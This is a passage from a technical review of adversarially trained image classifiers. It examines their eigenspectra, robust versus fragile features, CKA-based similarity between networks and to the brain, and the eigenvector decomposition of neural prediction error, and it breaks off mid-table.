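Other experiments also suggest that robust networks rely on coarser information. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), discussed by Kong and colleagues, found that adversarial training made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise but more sensitive to noise at low and middle frequencies. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) approximates an image, treated as a table of numbers, by adding up a few patterns, each the product of one column and one row. A rank-10 approximation uses ten patterns,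 which keep the broad layout but lose fine detail. In the paper's example, a ResNet50 trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 makes better guesses about such an image than a standard ResNet50. The rank here is a property of the image, so the result doesn't directly concern the dimensionality of the network's responses.

### Predictive but fragile features

Adversarial training may discourage networks from using fine detail because much of it is easy to alter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain many patterns that predict the correct label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. They call a feature robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within a set limit, and non-robust if it correlates with the label only in unaltered images.

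In the images described earlier, shape s is +1 for dogs and −1 for cars, and a faint texture t is +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cars. A unit that computes s and a unit that computes 100t both give 1 for a dog and −1 for a car, so they separate unaltered images equally well. Suppose an attacker can change s and t by up to 0.05 each. For a dog, the worst perturbation lowers the first unit's output to 0.95 and the second's to 100 × (0.01 − 0.05) = −4. During adversarial training, a network that relies on the texture gets every perturbed image wrong, so training to reduce the loss pushes it to rely on the shape instead.

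Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use fragile features by building a training set in which only those features were useful. To a person, every image in this set seems to have the wrong label. Networks trained on it still classified normal test images with non-trivial accuracy. The fragile features therefore carry information about the classes, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

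If there are many fragile features and each adds a little variance to the later components, a network that drops them will have a steeper spectrum. But relying on robust features does not always steepen the spectrum. In the four-network example given earlier, networks C and D had identical spectra, although one used the robust shape and the other the fragile texture.

In *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur tested whether fragile (non-robust) features affect the eigenspectrum. They passed four versions of the CIFAR10 images made by Ilyas and colleagues, including one with only robust features and one with only non-robust features, through a small convolutional network. The spectra of the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores, were the same for all four. In adversarially trained ResNet50 networks, the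 spectra differed slightly. This is weak evidence against a strong link between fragile features and the spectrum, because it covers only the penultimate layer, where a network has already discarded much of the image.

A newer account attributes fragility to superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. A perturbation can then change many features slightly, and the overlaps add these changes up to a large change in another feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy networks that compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct it. Networks with more features per dimension were easier to fool, with a correlation of about 0.99. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduces the finding that adversarial training lowers superposition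 in toy networks and attributes it to the networks dropping features entirely. This fits the idea that a robust network represents fewer things, but toy networks with a known list of features are far simpler than ResNet50.

### Training with l2 and l-infinity limits

The l2 and l-infinity limits allow different perturbations, so they could plausibly favour different features. Kong and colleagues do not isolate the effect of the norm, because their two main robust networks also differ in architecture and training strength. The l-infinity limit of 0.5/255 used for ResNet18 allows an l2 length of at most about 0.76, a quarter of the l2 limit of 3 used for ResNet50. The smaller improvement in ResNet18's spatial-frequency score could therefore come from weaker training alone.

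Their larger set offers somewhat better evidence. It includes two ResNet50 networks trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, one with the TRADES method and the other with a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. Robust networks in the set generally had higher exponents than their standard counterparts, so the effect is probably not limited to l2 training.

Canatar and colleagues compared ResNet50 checkpoints trained with an l2 limit of 3 and an l-infinity limit of 4/255, and found that their errors in predicting neurons were spread in much the same way. These errors depend on eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues, so the two networks could still have different exponents. The available data show no clear difference between the norms, but they are too limited to rule one out.

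### A robust network with more dimensions

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *The Easy Path to Robustness* that adversarial training increases the number of dimensions a network uses. They trained two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance in the 512-unit penultimate layer. The standard network required 12, while a robust network trained with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 required 143.

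This count and effective dimensionality are sensitive to different parts of the spectrum, so either can change much more than the other. In the table of idealised spectra above, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 reduces effective dimensionality by a factor of fifteen but the 95% count only from 905 to 688. Conversely, suppose nine equal components hold 96% of the variance and 503 small ones share the rest equally. The 95% count is 9 and the effective dimensionality is 9.8. If the nine components hold 80% instead, the count rises to 387 but the effective dimensionality only to 14. The ratio of 143 to 12 may therefore overstate how much the geometry changed, though the change is still in the opposite direction from the ImageNet result.

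The standard network's low figure is probably caused by neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after a network classifies all its training images correctly. The penultimate layer's responses to images of one class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. Ten such points span nine dimensions, just as three points span a flat triangle. In a fully collapsed network, nine components would therefore hold all the variance, which is close to the 12 found here. Similarly, *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that a network trained to separate just two CIFAR10 classes had penultimate features in only two dimensions.

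Robustness does not by itself prevent neural collapse. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet18 and another convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 400 passes through the data. Features of the training images collapsed under both standard and ordinary adversarial training, though the robust networks kept more variation within each class. They reached similar conclusions with l2 and l-infinity limits on the adversarial perturbations.

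The exception was TRADES, the method that Ramesh and colleagues used. TRADES minimises the loss on the original images plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy, whereas ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss on perturbed images. Su and colleagues found no collapse after TRADES training, and their measures of departure from collapse were about ten times as large as after ordinary adversarial training. Much of the gap between 143 and 12 may therefore come from the TRADES objective.

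The choice of images also matters, and Ramesh and colleagues do not specify whether they used training or test images. Collapse is weaker on test images, and Su and colleagues found it even weaker in robust networks than in standard ones. So on test images, ordinary adversarial training might also produce a final layer with more dimensions than standard training does.

The ImageNet result covers layers throughout the network, and the CIFAR10 result covers only the end of one. Standard training affects these places in opposite ways. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) measured exponents at every layer of three networks trained on CIFAR10, fitting components 11 to 200. The images had an exponent of 1.35.

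| Network trained on CIFAR10 | Lowest exponent in the intermediate layers | Exponent in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Convolutional network | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet20 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

The same network can therefore look high-dimensional in the middle and low-dimensional at the end. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) describes the same pattern, with the eigenspectrum declining slowly in the intermediate layers and quickly in the final layers. The penultimate features of a ResNet are also averaged over all positions in the image, which removes variation in where things appear. Canatar and colleagues kept every position for their main analysis and found that averaging generally made the activations worse at predicting neurons, which suggests that averaging discards useful variation.

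One study has followed the effect of adversarial training through the layers of a single network, though with a different measure. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the number of effective features as

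F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The number of effective features, F, is 8 if eight features have equal shares and close to 1 if one feature dominates. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, adversarial training cut F by up to 50% in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers, and increased it by up to four times in the deep layers.

This pattern matches both conflicting results, with fewer dimensions early in the network, as in the ImageNet spectra, and more late, as in the count of 143. It does not directly confirm them, because effective features need not be perpendicular and can outnumber a layer's units, while principal components are always perpendicular and cannot outnumber the units. The results also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features.

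Bereska and colleagues also found that the direction of the effect depends on how hard the task is for the network. On small images of digits and clothing, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features when the network had only two classes to separate, and cut it by up to 60% with ten classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. When they narrowed ResNet18 to a quarter of its width, the expansion in the late layers vanished. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more varied images, so adversarial training on it would reduce the number of features in ResNet50 if this trend held, but they did not test this at that scale.

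The effect of collapse on a spectrum also depends on the number of classes. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, every component after the ninth has close to zero variance. With 1,000 classes, 999 components would have roughly equal variance, so the spectrum would be almost flat from the 10th component to the 999th. If adversarial training weakens collapse, it could raise the dimensionality of a final layer on CIFAR10 but make the spectrum of a final layer on ImageNet steeper. This is a hypothesis, and the standard ImageNet networks are probably far from complete collapse.

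Schaeffer and colleagues measured the eigenspectra of the penultimate layers of CIFAR10 ResNet50 networks trained with l2 limits of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The exponents, fitted over components 10 to 316, were all near 4, including that of the standard network. One would expect an exponent this high if the nine components that separate the ten classes hold nearly all the variance and the fit covers only what is left. The results also show that a large change in robustness need not obviously change the penultimate layer's exponent.

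The evidence favours an explanation based on class clustering and on which layer is measured. The early and middle layers of a robust ResNet lose some dimensions, while its final layer can keep variation that a standard network removes. The size of the CIFAR10 effect is probably also partly due to TRADES and the 95% count. A decisive experiment would measure the same spectra at every layer of networks trained by each method on each dataset.

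Dimensionality can also be measured for a set of images instead of a network's responses. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the effective dimensionality of the set of images that a network assigns to a given class, which it calls the perceptual manifold. Across a group of ImageNet networks, this dimensionality was lower for networks with higher accuracy under l-infinity attack. When the set of images that a network classifies as "dog" is smaller, an attacker has fewer directions in which to reach it from a picture of something else. This agrees with the idea that robust networks are more selective, but a network could have a small perceptual manifold and still respond to photographs in many dimensions.

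### Dependence on the images

Every exponent above also depends on the images shown to the network. When Canatar and colleagues switched from textures to photographs of objects, they found the reversal between early and late stages in a robust ResNet50, so adversarial training does not remove this dependence.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the dimensionality of the images affects the spectrum of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. They reduced the images to their first 8, 4 or 1 principal components and compared the network's penultimate layer with the results Stringer and colleagues got from mouse V1 using similarly reduced photographs.

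| Images | Exponent, mouse V1 | Exponent, network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Reduced to 8 dimensions | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| Reduced to 4 dimensions | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| Reduced to 1 dimension | 3.51 | 1.20 |
| Whitened (correlations between pixels removed) | 1.06 | 1.51 |

The eigenspectra of the network and the mouse look almost identical on the original images. They diverge on the other images, and the image changes that steepen the mouse spectrum most are not the ones that steepen the network's. A match between a network's exponent and V1's on one set of photographs is therefore weak evidence that the two represent images in the same way.

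The spectrum's dependence on the images also limits how far the ImageNet result carries over to the brain recordings. The V1 and V2 recordings that Canatar and colleagues used cover 135 textures, which allow at most 135 components, so an exponent can't be fitted from the 10th to the 999th component. For those data, the relevant spectrum is the one each network produces on the textures.

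## Do adversarially trained networks come to represent images alike?

Two networks can have the same eigenspectrum and still mainly distinguish different things, as networks A and B did earlier. Testing whether adversarial training pushes different networks towards the same representation therefore requires a measure that compares eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues. Most researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA). By that measure, robust networks become more alike on ImageNet, but the result is weaker on other image sets, and networks with similar representations often still give different answers.

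### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare two sets of responses to the same images, however many units each network has. After subtracting each unit's average response, it measures how well the networks' Gram matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, agree about which images are alike:

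CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over every pair of images. CKA is 1 if the matrices are identical apart from their overall scale, and 0 if the networks share no pattern of variation. Rotating a network's responses among its units, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does, whereas an encoding model can undo such stretching with its weights.

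If the first network has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, and the second has μⱼ and wⱼ, the same quantity is

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(vᵢ·wⱼ)² / (√Σ λᵢ² × √Σ μⱼ²)

The squared term is 1 when two eigenvectors coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Networks A and B both have eigenvalues of 36 and 4, but the pattern with the larger eigenvalue in A has the smaller one in B. Their CKA is therefore (36 × 4 + 4 × 36) / (36² + 4²), or 0.22, even though a regression on either network reproduces the other perfectly.

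CKA depends mostly on the large principal components, because it weights each overlap by the product of two eigenvalues. Suppose a network has 1,000 components with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a copy of it keeps only the first ten. The copy loses 61% of the variance, yet its CKA with the original is 0.97. This limitation is serious here because the exponents of ResNet50 describe the later components, which hardly affect CKA. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which removing small components made a linear classifier much less accurate, but CKA did not reflect the loss.

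CKA can also fall sharply when only one image's response changes. Davari and colleagues proved that as that response moves farther from the rest, CKA between the original and altered sets of responses approaches a small limit. With 10,000 images, an effective dimensionality of 100 and an altered response that was originally of average size, their formula gives a limit of about 0.001.

CKA on ordinary images also doesn't measure how a network would respond to altered ones. Networks C and D have a CKA of exactly 1, even though one relies on an animal's shape and the other on a faint texture.

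### Similarity between architectures

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, addressed this last problem. They compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet and found an average CKA of 0.67 between pairs on ordinary validation images. They argued that this overestimates similarity, because networks that use different features can still look alike if those features occur together in images. In an example from Jones's blog post *a better index of similarity*, one network detects cats' ears and another detects cats' tails. Since most pictures with ears also have tails, the two networks respond alike.

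Jones and colleagues addressed this problem with image inversion. They took a photograph of one class, such as a toucan, and used gradient descent to change it until one network's last layer before the class scores responded as it did to a photograph of another class, such as a cat. With the tail-detecting network, this would produce a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears, and the ear-detecting network would not respond to it. Standard networks were much less similar to each other on these images than on ordinary ones. Similarity rose as the networks became more robust, even between different architectures, and they concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

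Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) developed a similar test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They generated images that one network represents almost identically to the originals, then used CKA to compare a second network's responses to the two sets. A high score means that image changes that barely affect the first network's responses also barely affect the second's. They trained pairs of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10, limiting adversarial perturbations to an l2 norm of 1 for the robust ones.

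| Pair of ResNet18 networks | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 |
| Both robust | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 |
| One robust, one standard | 0.536 | 0.405, 0.509 |

On ordinary images, adversarial training appears to make a pair of networks slightly less alike. The inverted images show that the two standard networks shared much less than their CKA suggested, while the two robust networks shared nearly everything the test could detect.

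The test starts its search from random noise, so it samples only some of the images that the first network represents alike. When Nanda and colleagues instead searched for the images that the second network represented most differently, the score fell below 0.1 for both standard and robust pairs. They also trained ResNet18 networks with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART. The networks had similar accuracy to one another, both with and without attacks, but shared invariance between methods was only about 0.5 across layers, and was highest between TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. So robustness to small perturbations does not by itself determine which other changes a network ignores.

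Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim of universality on more datasets and with three measures besides CKA. They used l2 limits of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and stopped at 1 on CIFAR10. On the full ImageNet, similarity rose with the limit on all four measures. On the other two datasets, similarity on ordinary images rose with the limit on only one measure, which compares just the ten nearest neighbours of each image. Similarity on inverted images rose with robustness on all three datasets.

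On ordinary images, two robust networks gave the same label less often than two standard ones, and agreement fell as the perturbation limit rose. The lower accuracy of robust networks would explain some of this, since two networks that are both wrong can give different labels. But Klabunde and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from the final classifying layer. When they trained a new final layer on the frozen representations of ImageNet networks trained with a limit of 3, most pairs agreed more often than the original robust networks did, and more often than standard networks, despite being less accurate. Apparently the robust representations had much in common that the original classifying layers had used differently.

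### Similarity within a robust network

The comparisons so far used the last layer before the class scores. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, computed CKA between every pair of layers. They trained a wide ResNet (one with more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet) on CIFAR10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, and ResNet50 networks on ImageNette and ImageWoof, two small subsets of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. They used ten steps of projected gradient descent in training and twenty in testing.

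In a standard network, neighbouring layers form blocks, with similar representations within each block and different ones between blocks. In the robust networks these blocks faded, and layers far apart became similar. The effect grew with the perturbation limit, and making the wide ResNet ten times wider hardly changed it. CKA between a robust network and a standard one of the same design was low. Networks trained with l2 and l-infinity limits were about as similar to each other as two networks trained with the same norm, which agrees with the previous section, where the norms showed no clear difference. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same rise in similarity between layers for several training methods, including contrastive learning, in which a network learns to respond alike to altered copies of an image.

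Cianfarani and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is a harder task that uses more of a network's capacity, which leaves its layers less specialised. The results could also reflect how CKA measures similarity. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that the blocks of similar layers in large standard networks come from a few images with similar characteristics that dominate the CKA score. Adversarial training might reduce the influence of such images. Layers could also score as similar because they share a few large components, even if they differ in many small ones.

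Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each network's responses to original and perturbed images. In standard networks, the responses were similar in the early layers (up to the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets), and CKA then fell to nearly zero by the end. In robust networks, they stayed similar until about the last ten layers. Each convolution, normalisation, activation and pooling step counts as a layer, so ten layers make up roughly one block of three convolutions in ResNet50.

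### Stable representations and robust accuracy

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) found that defences can rank in opposite orders when judged by how little a network's responses change under attack and by how well it keeps its accuracy. They trained 48 small fully connected networks, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Three networks had standard training, and the other 45 were each trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation limits.

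For each image, they measured how far a perturbation moved the second hidden layer's response relative to the typical distance between two images. They also checked whether the original image was still among the ten nearest neighbours of its perturbed copy. The network trained on the attack they label l-infinity lost the least accuracy under its own attack, yet its representations moved the most on average across the three attacks. The table gives results at the second-highest perturbation limit, which was 1 for l2 and 16/255 for the other attacks.

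| Training attack | Average l2 length of the attack | Accuracy lost under that attack (points) | Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.33 | 18.6 | 72.1% |
| l2 | 0.76 | 22.0 | 68.4% |
| "l-infinity" | 0.32 | 8.9 | 53.1% |
| None | – | – | 29.6% |

Much of the reversal comes from how they built the attacks. Their l-infinity attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the most influential pixel changes by the full limit, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by that much. The "l-infinity" network therefore did well on the same weak attack it was trained on. When all the networks were tested with the fast gradient sign method, the three defences ranked in the same order by accuracy as by representational stability.

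The results also depended on the space in which neighbours were measured. Ismalej and colleagues first compressed the 64 units to three dimensions, where the original image was among the nearest neighbours for only 55% of perturbed images in the "l-infinity" network at this limit, averaged over the attacks. In the uncompressed space, the figure was about 87% even for the undefended network under the fast gradient sign method.

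These numbers are weak evidence about ResNet50, a far larger convolutional network that distinguishes a hundred times as many classes and is trained against multi-step attacks. Unequal attacks are a problem for ResNet50 too, because MadryLab attacked each robust network with the norm and limit used in its training. The resulting accuracies therefore do not show which network is harder to fool.

### Why robust networks might converge

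The theory of fragile features could explain why adversarially trained networks converge. Suppose ten features of an image predict its label equally well, and nine of them are fragile. If two standard networks each rely on one feature chosen at random, they rely on the same one a tenth of the time. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the nine fragile features, so both networks have to rely on the tenth.

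Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a general version of the idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. If two networks' responses match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, then every unit in the earlier layer that the task really uses matches a single unit in the other network, up to scale. If a layer has d units and any network of that design needs at least m of them to solve the task, at least a fraction m/d must match in this way, which is three quarters for a task that needs 48 of 64 units. They also prove that, for networks no larger than a hard task requires, a linear match at the last layer implies a match at the layers before it.

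Adversarial training plausibly makes the task harder in this sense, but the theorems concern tasks in general, and ResNet50 meets their conditions poorly, partly because it probably has many more units than it needs. The match at the last layer is also doubtful, since Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks agree less in their predictions than standard networks do. The theory makes convergence plausible but does not show that adversarial training on ImageNet is hard enough to produce it.

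### From other networks to the brain

Convergence among these networks could also suggest that they resemble the brain. Jones raises the possibility in the blog post that only a few representations can both classify objects and withstand small perturbations. The brain does both, so it should then have one of those representations too. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* offers some related evidence. It compared networks of many designs with human brain scans and found that the dimensions common to all the networks were the most brain-like. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. However, the study did not single out robust networks, and so few dimensions might capture only coarse distinctions between images.

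Robust networks may resemble each other for reasons other than robustness, because they have much else in common. They typically learn from the same labelled photographs, by gradient descent, against perturbations within a mathematical limit that evolution never imposed on the brain. Any of these could make their representations more alike without making them more like those in V1 or IT. Shared invariance is low between networks trained with different robust methods, which suggests that the exact training objective matters a good deal.

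The geometry of CKA also limits the argument, because two networks can be similar to each other and still differ in their similarity to a brain area. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices treated as vectors, so two networks with a CKA of 0.94 are 20 degrees apart. If one of them has a CKA of 0.3 with a brain area, an angle of 73 degrees, the other's CKA with that area can be anywhere from 0 to 0.61. If the two networks have a CKA of 0.67 with each other, the range is 0 to 0.91. Convergence makes it more likely that robust networks will get similar brain scores, but those scores could all be low.

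Similarity scores between networks are also a poor guide to similarity with the brain. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that CKA underestimates similarity when a recording includes only a small part of a neural population, as every recording from the visual cortex does. In comparisons with human brain scans, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that CKA gave higher scores to a higher visual area, and lower scores to early visual cortex, than a measure based on the distances between pairs of images. Testing whether robust networks are converging on the brain therefore requires direct comparisons, such as encoding models, image-by-image correlations between networks' and monkeys' decisions, and tests of whether the same perturbation directions affect both.

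## How can the error in predicting neurons be divided among a network's eigenvectors?

An encoding model compares a network with a brain area directly, but it gives only one score for each stage of the network. To explain that score, Canatar and colleagues split the neural prediction error E_g into parts, one for each eigenvector of the network's Gram matrix. Each part depends on the network's eigenvalues, how much of the neural response lies along that eigenvector, and the number of training images.

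The mathematics for dividing the error comes from machine learning. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derived the split for kernel regression, which predicts from a table of similarities between inputs. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) added the effect of noise and tested the formulas on images. Both papers used methods from statistical physics. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) reached the same formulas with mostly linear algebra, and the derivation below follows that paper.

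### The Gram matrix and the alignment coefficients

Ridge regression seems to depend on the activation of every unit in a stage, but its predictions depend only on the table of similarities between images, the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ. Suppose p of the P images are training images. Without a ridge penalty, the predicted responses to all P images are

Ŷ = K_all,train (K_train)⁻¹ Y_train

K_train is the part of the Gram matrix that compares the training images with one another, and K_all,train is the part that compares every image with the training images. The prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of the neuron's responses to the training images. The weights depend only on the Gram matrix, so two networks with the same Gram matrix predict every neuron equally well.

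Adding up the P eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, each scaled to length 1, in the right proportions reproduces any neuron's responses to those images. The alignment coefficient W_i measures how much of the response follows the i-th pattern:

W_i = ‖Yᵀv_i‖² / ‖Y‖²

A neuron's alignment coefficients add up to 1. For example, suppose a neuron fires 6, 4, 2 and 0 spikes for a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a car indoors and a car outdoors. If the network's eigenvectors are the overall level, dog versus car, indoors versus outdoors, and the interaction between those two contrasts, its coefficients are 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 and 0. The overall level is included because the theory uses the Gram matrix of the raw activations, without subtracting each unit's average.

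### How much of each pattern the regression learns

The alignment coefficients describe what the regression has to learn. The next step is to work out how much of each pattern it learns from p training images.

1. The regression is linear, so it turns the neuron's true mixture of patterns into a predicted mixture. A table T describes this conversion. Its diagonal entry T_ii is the share of pattern i that the regression recovers, and its other entries measure how much one pattern leaks into the prediction of another. Simon and colleagues call the diagonal entry the "learnability" of the pattern, L_i. It lies between 0 and 1.
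2. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to exactly p, whichever images are in the training set. Each training image therefore supplies one unit of learnability, and the patterns compete for it.
3. The remaining steps average over random choices of training images. They assume that the values of the eigenvectors at the training images behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Such draws are just as likely if one pattern changes sign, but the leaks to and from that pattern would then change sign too. The leaks therefore average to zero.
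4. Separating pattern i from the rest gives L_i = pλ_i / (pλ_i + κ_i), where κ_i depends only on the other patterns. With many patterns, leaving one out hardly matters, so every pattern has nearly the same κ.
5. The sum rule from step 2 then fixes κ. It is the positive number for which the shares pλ_i / (pλ_i + κ) add up to p.

A ridge penalty α_reg uses up some of the learnability, and the condition becomes the equation that Canatar and colleagues use:

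κ = α_reg + κ Σ λ_i / (pλ_i + κ)

κ appears on both sides, so in general a computer has to search for the value that fits. Here λ_i is the eigenvalue of the Gram matrix divided by P. Without a penalty the scale makes no difference, because multiplying all the eigenvalues by a constant multiplies κ by the same constant.

κ behaves like a penalty even when the researcher sets none. The regression learns most of any pattern for which pλ_i is much larger than κ and almost none of a pattern for which it is much smaller. κ shrinks as p grows, so weaker and weaker patterns come within reach.

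On average, then, the prediction misses a share 1 − L_i of pattern i, which leaves a squared error of (1 − L_i)² W_i. Any particular training set adds further error, because the leaks average to zero across training sets but not within one. This multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ), where γ = (1/p) Σ L_i². The remaining error on a pattern, as a share of its original size, is therefore

E_i(p) = (1 − L_i)² / (1 − γ) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλ_i + κ)²]

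and the neural prediction error is the sum over all the patterns:

E_g(p) = Σ W_i E_i(p)

Canatar and colleagues call each term W_i E_i(p) an error mode. With no training images, every E_i is 1, so E_g is also 1.

### An example with four images

Suppose a network's strongest pattern across the four images is dog versus car, with an eigenvalue of 3, and the other three patterns have eigenvalues of 1. The regression has two training images and no ridge penalty.

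The equation for κ becomes 3/(6 + κ) + 3/(2 + κ) = 1, which simplifies to κ² + 2κ − 12 = 0. The positive solution is κ = √13 − 1, or 2.606. The learnability of the strong pattern is 6/8.606 = 0.697, and that of each of the three weak patterns is 2/4.606 = 0.434. These four values add up to 2, the number of training images. Since γ is 0.526, the remaining error is 0.193 on the strong pattern and 0.675 on each weak one.

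The same network, with the same eigenvalues, can predict two populations of neurons with different errors because their responses align differently with its eigenvectors. If 70% of a population's response follows the dog-or-car pattern and 10% follows each of the other three, the error is 0.7 × 0.193 + 0.3 × 0.675 = 0.338. If 10% follows the dog-or-car pattern and 30% follows each of the other three, the error is 0.1 × 0.193 + 0.9 × 0.675 = 0.627.

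The table extends the calculation to other numbers of training images. The last column is for a network with four equal eigenvalues, whose error is the same for every population.

| Training images | κ | Error left on the strong pattern | Error left on each weak pattern | E_g, first population | E_g, second population | E_g, equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
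| 1 | 4.162 | 0.474 | 0.913 | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.606 | 0.193 | 0.675 | 0.338 | 0.627 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.243 | 0.061 | 0.354 | 0.149 | 0.324 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uneven spectrum makes the first population easier to predict and the second harder, so whether an eigenspectrum helps predict neurons depends on which eigenvectors the neurons' responses align with.

This example is a hard test of the formula, because the derivation assumes many images and random-looking eigenvectors and the example has neither. Running the regression on each of the six possible training pairs from the four images gives an average error of 0.300 for the first population and 0.650 for the second. The formula gives 0.338 and 0.627.

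These errors are all computed over both the training images and the held-out ones. The regression fits the two training images perfectly, so all the error comes from the other two. If those two account for half of the total squared response, the error relative to the response they evoke is twice as large, 0.676 and 1.254, and for the second population the regression does worse on new images than predicting a response of zero. Canatar and colleagues also compute E_g over all P images. Since the regression fits the 60% used for training almost exactly, the error on held-out images alone is about 2.5 times E_g. An E_g of 0.4 in their results is therefore about as good as predicting zero for every new image.

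### Spectral bias and alignment

The formula for E_i implies that, for any number of training images, the regression leaves less error on patterns with larger eigenvalues. This tendency is the network's spectral bias. It is strong when the eigenspectrum falls steeply and absent when all the eigenvalues are equal.

A strong spectral bias can make predictions of some patterns worse than no prediction. If the eigenvalues in the example were 9, 1, 1 and 1, one training image would cut the error on the strong pattern to 0.28 but raise it to 1.25 on each weak pattern, because the regression would wrongly attribute part of the weak patterns to the strong one and generalise from that. Simon and colleagues found that, with few training images and no ridge penalty, the error rises on any pattern whose eigenvalue is less than Σλ² / (2Σλ).

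Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan call how well the neurons match the network's strong patterns task-model alignment. They illustrated it with two regressions on handwritten digits from MNIST, one telling 0s from 1s and the other 8s from 9s. Both used a similarity table derived from an infinitely wide two-layer network. The eigenvalues were nearly the same in the two tasks, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s because more of what the regression had to learn lay along the first few eigenvectors.

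They also proved that, for a fixed set of eigenvalues, moving some of the response from a weaker pattern to a stronger one lowers the error for any number of training images, as long as there is no noise. This rule can't be used to rank two different networks on the same neurons, because their eigenvalues and eigenvectors generally both differ.

Spectral bias also explains why rankings of networks depend on training set size, as when the late stage of ResNet18 went from best to worst at predicting IT. With few training images, the error modes of weak patterns stay close to their starting values. They shrink only with more images, and a network's error then depends on how much of the neural response those patterns account for and how weak they are. According to Simon and colleagues, each additional training image helps most with the patterns that the regression has about half learned.

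### Error mode radius and dimension

A set of 3,200 images gives 3,200 error modes, too many to compare across networks one at a time. Canatar and colleagues summarise them with two numbers. Writing W̃_i for the error mode W_i E_i(p), the error mode radius and dimension are

R_em = √(Σ W̃_i²)

D_em = (Σ W̃_i)² / Σ W̃_i²

The dimension is the participation ratio again, this time applied to errors instead of eigenvalues. It is 1 if all the error comes from a single eigenvector and P if every eigenvector contributes equally. Multiplying the radius by the square root of the dimension cancels the sum of squares and leaves the total error:

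R_em × √D_em = Σ W̃_i = E_g

The table gives both numbers for the two populations in the example and for two invented sets of error modes that have the same total.

| Error modes | E_g | R_em | D_em |
|---|---|---|---|
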